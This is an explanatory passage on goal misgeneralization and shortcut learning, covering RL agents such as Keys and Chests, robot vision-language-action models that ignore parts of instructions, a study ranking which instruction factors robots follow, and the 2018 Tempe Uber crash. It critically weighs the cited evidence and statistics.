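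They also count some shortcuts in image classification as goal misgeneralization. For example, one skin-lesion classifier was more likely to call a lesion malignant if the photograph included a ruler. The closest counterpart to the CoinRun agent is therefore a classifier that uses a shortcut, not one that fails to extrapolate. They define a goal by behaviour alone, so the model need not represent the goal internally or want anything.

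The grid also describes most real tasks less well. An experimenter with a list of factors can find every empty cell, but nobody has a complete list of the features that accompanied the intended goal in an ordinary training set. Shah and colleagues point out that many such features never change during training. In their hypothetical example, a scheduling assistant learns before the COVID-19 pandemic to book restaurants for a user's meetings, and keeps doing so once the user prefers video calls.

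An agent can also learn the wrong goal when no combination is missing from training. Langosco and colleagues' version of Keys and Chests rewards the agent only for opening chests, and each chest uses up one key. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so almost every key was worth collecting. When the researchers reversed the ratio, the agent often collected all the keys before opening the remaining chests, although half of the keys were useless. Keys and chests had appeared together throughout training, so only their relative numbers were new.

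Large pretrained models have seen far more combinations than any of these agents, so they should have fewer gaps. But further training on a narrow set of tasks can introduce new correlations, as in the robot experiments below.

None of these studies shows how common goal misgeneralization is. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that they designed many of their examples to produce it, and Langosco and colleagues chose test environments that separate the goal from its substitute.

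### Robots that ignore part of the instruction

A vision-language-action model controls a robot using camera images and a written instruction. Developers often fine-tune a pretrained model on demonstrations. If each scene in the demonstrations occurs with only one instruction, the robot can succeed without using the instruction.

*LangForce* (2026) trained a model without instructions. It completed 44.6% of attempts at 24 simulated tasks, compared with 47.8% for a model that received them. Success on these tasks is therefore weak evidence that the second model used its instructions, though the result does not show that it ignored them.

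Changing the instruction but not the scene is a more direct test. In *LIBERO-Plus* (2025), researchers told robots to pick up a different object from the one in the original task. In nearly all trials, the robots still picked up the original object, for example alphabet soup instead of butter. *LIBERO-PRO* (2025) reports a model that made almost the same movements when the instruction was a meaningless string of letters. It also reached for a bottle of salad dressing that the researchers had removed.

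These failures are not necessarily goal misgeneralization. A robot that reaches for a missing bottle may have memorized a movement for that scene instead of learning to seek the bottle. Moving the bottle would help distinguish these explanations, since a robot that seeks the bottle should reach for it in its new position.

*Unmasking the Illusion of Embodied Reasoning in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) comes closer to a factor grid by testing new pairings of objects and locations that had all appeared in training. The model Being-H0.5 succeeded in all attempts when told to take the top object and in 95% when told to take a red object at the top. It failed when told to take the bottom or blue object, and often grasped the upper one regardless of the instruction. A new combination can also make a robot break down instead of competently carrying out the wrong action. One robot that had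 learned to move down for red objects stalled when the red object was at the top, possibly because the instruction and the image prompted opposite movements that cancelled out.

In *Scale Up Strategically*, Qi, Ye and colleagues (2026) measured which parts of an instruction robots rely on. Their simulated tasks have five factors: verb, colour, object, size and position. For each pair of factors, they fine-tuned a model on 300 demonstrations, again using a grid in which each value of one factor occurred with only one value of the other.

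Suppose the training data pair blue with stars and red with cups. At test time, the instruction is "grasp the blue cup", and the scene contains only a blue star and a red cup. If the robot takes the star, it has followed the colour, and if it takes the cup, it has followed the object. Qi and colleagues summarize the choices as

dominance = (N₁ − N₂) / (N₁ + N₂)

where N₁ and N₂ are the numbers of trials in which the robot followed the first and the second factor. A value of 0 means that it followed each equally often. For colour against object, a model called π0.5 had a dominance of 57.3%, so it followed the colour in about 79% of these trials.

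Qi and colleagues tested six models and ranked the factors, from most to least dominant, as colour, object, position, verb and size. One model, OpenVLA-oft, departed from this order. Colour's place above object and size is much better supported than its place above the verb. Colour led object by 18 to 57 points and size by 31 to 56 points in all six models, but it led the verb by only 1 to 7 points in five of them. Qi and colleagues counted any difference above 5 points as dominance, but with 400 trials per pair, the standard error is about 5 points for differences near zero, and more if some trials do not count towards either factor.

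A language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, judged videos of the trials and agreed with human judges on 88.7% of a sample. The example scene also has no correct object, so the measure shows which factor a robot prefers when it cannot satisfy both. In tests that involve a verb, however, the robot could carry out the instruction correctly.

### Choosing which demonstrations to collect

Qi and colleagues then used the ranking to decide which combinations to demonstrate. For two factors, their method pairs one value of the neglected factor with every value of the dominant one, and adds a diagonal band that pairs most values with two values of the other factor. They compared it with random selection and with an L-shaped selection, which varies one factor at a time.

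The real-robot experiment used three tasks with four values for each of two factors, making 16 instructions per task. The table shows successes out of 48 attempts.

| Task | Factors | Demonstrations | L-shaped | Random | Based on the ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Put a bun in a steamer | colour, position | 100 | 11 | 18 | 26 |
| Put a bun in a steamer | colour, position | 200 | 18 | 23 | 31 |
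| Add a topping to a pizza | position, object | 100 | 17 | 24 | 30 |
| Handle a cup | verb, colour | 100 | 18 | 23 | 32 |

Across all four rows, the new method succeeded in 62% of attempts, compared with 46% for random selection and 33% for the L shape. The lead is so consistent that chance variation between attempts is unlikely to explain it. However, the attempts covered all 16 instructions, including those in the training data, so the totals do not show how much of the improvement came from new combinations.

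Qi and colleagues also conclude that their method needs only half as many demonstrations. On the real robot, it succeeded 26 times with 100 demonstrations, while random selection succeeded 23 times with 200, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The simulations also support this conclusion, since the method did better with 400 demonstrations than the alternatives did with 800 when all five factors varied.

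With only 100 demonstrations of the bun task, spreading them across all 16 instructions left about six for each and gave much worse results than concentrating them on fewer combinations. The number of examples per combination can therefore matter when examples are scarce, unlike in Uselis and colleagues' much larger image datasets.

The method did not solve the problem of size. On new pairings of verb and size, one model succeeded in 51% of attempts with this method and 68% with random selection. Qi and colleagues suggest that size is inherently hard because it depends on comparing objects.

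In September 2026, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) still described vision-language-action models as brittle when the visual setting changes, in *Disentangling Spurious Correlations in Vision-Language-Action Models via Predicting Domain-Invariant Latent Lookahead*. To address this, they train the model to predict future states in a representation that separates the task from the appearance of the scene, and they report improvements in simulation and on real robots.

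### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an automated test vehicle operated by Uber struck and killed a woman who was walking her bicycle across a street in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board states in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) that the road was dry and lit by street lights, and that the woman was crossing outside a crosswalk.

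The report, as quoted by Bus & Motorcoach News, says that the system detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before impact and tracked her until the crash, but never correctly classified her as a pedestrian or predicted her path. The operator, who was supposed to supervise the vehicle, was looking down towards her phone. The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause.

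The findings above establish that the system misclassified the woman, but not that its training data lacked similar scenes. The crash resembles a missing combination because a pedestrian, a bicycle and a place without a crosswalk are each familiar alone, but a hand-written rule about where to expect pedestrians or badly designed tracking software could have caused the same error. The findings also describe a failure of capability, since the system did not recognize a person and predict her movement. They give no reason to think that the vehicle was competently pursuing a wrong goal.

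Fortune (2019) reported that Uber told the NTSB its revised software would have identified the woman correctly and started braking more than four seconds before the original impact. Even if Uber's claim is correct, it does not identify the cause, because Uber had made extensive changes to the system. To test the explanation based on missing combinations, investigators would have to train the original system with and without scenes of people walking bicycles away from crosswalks and keep everything else the same.
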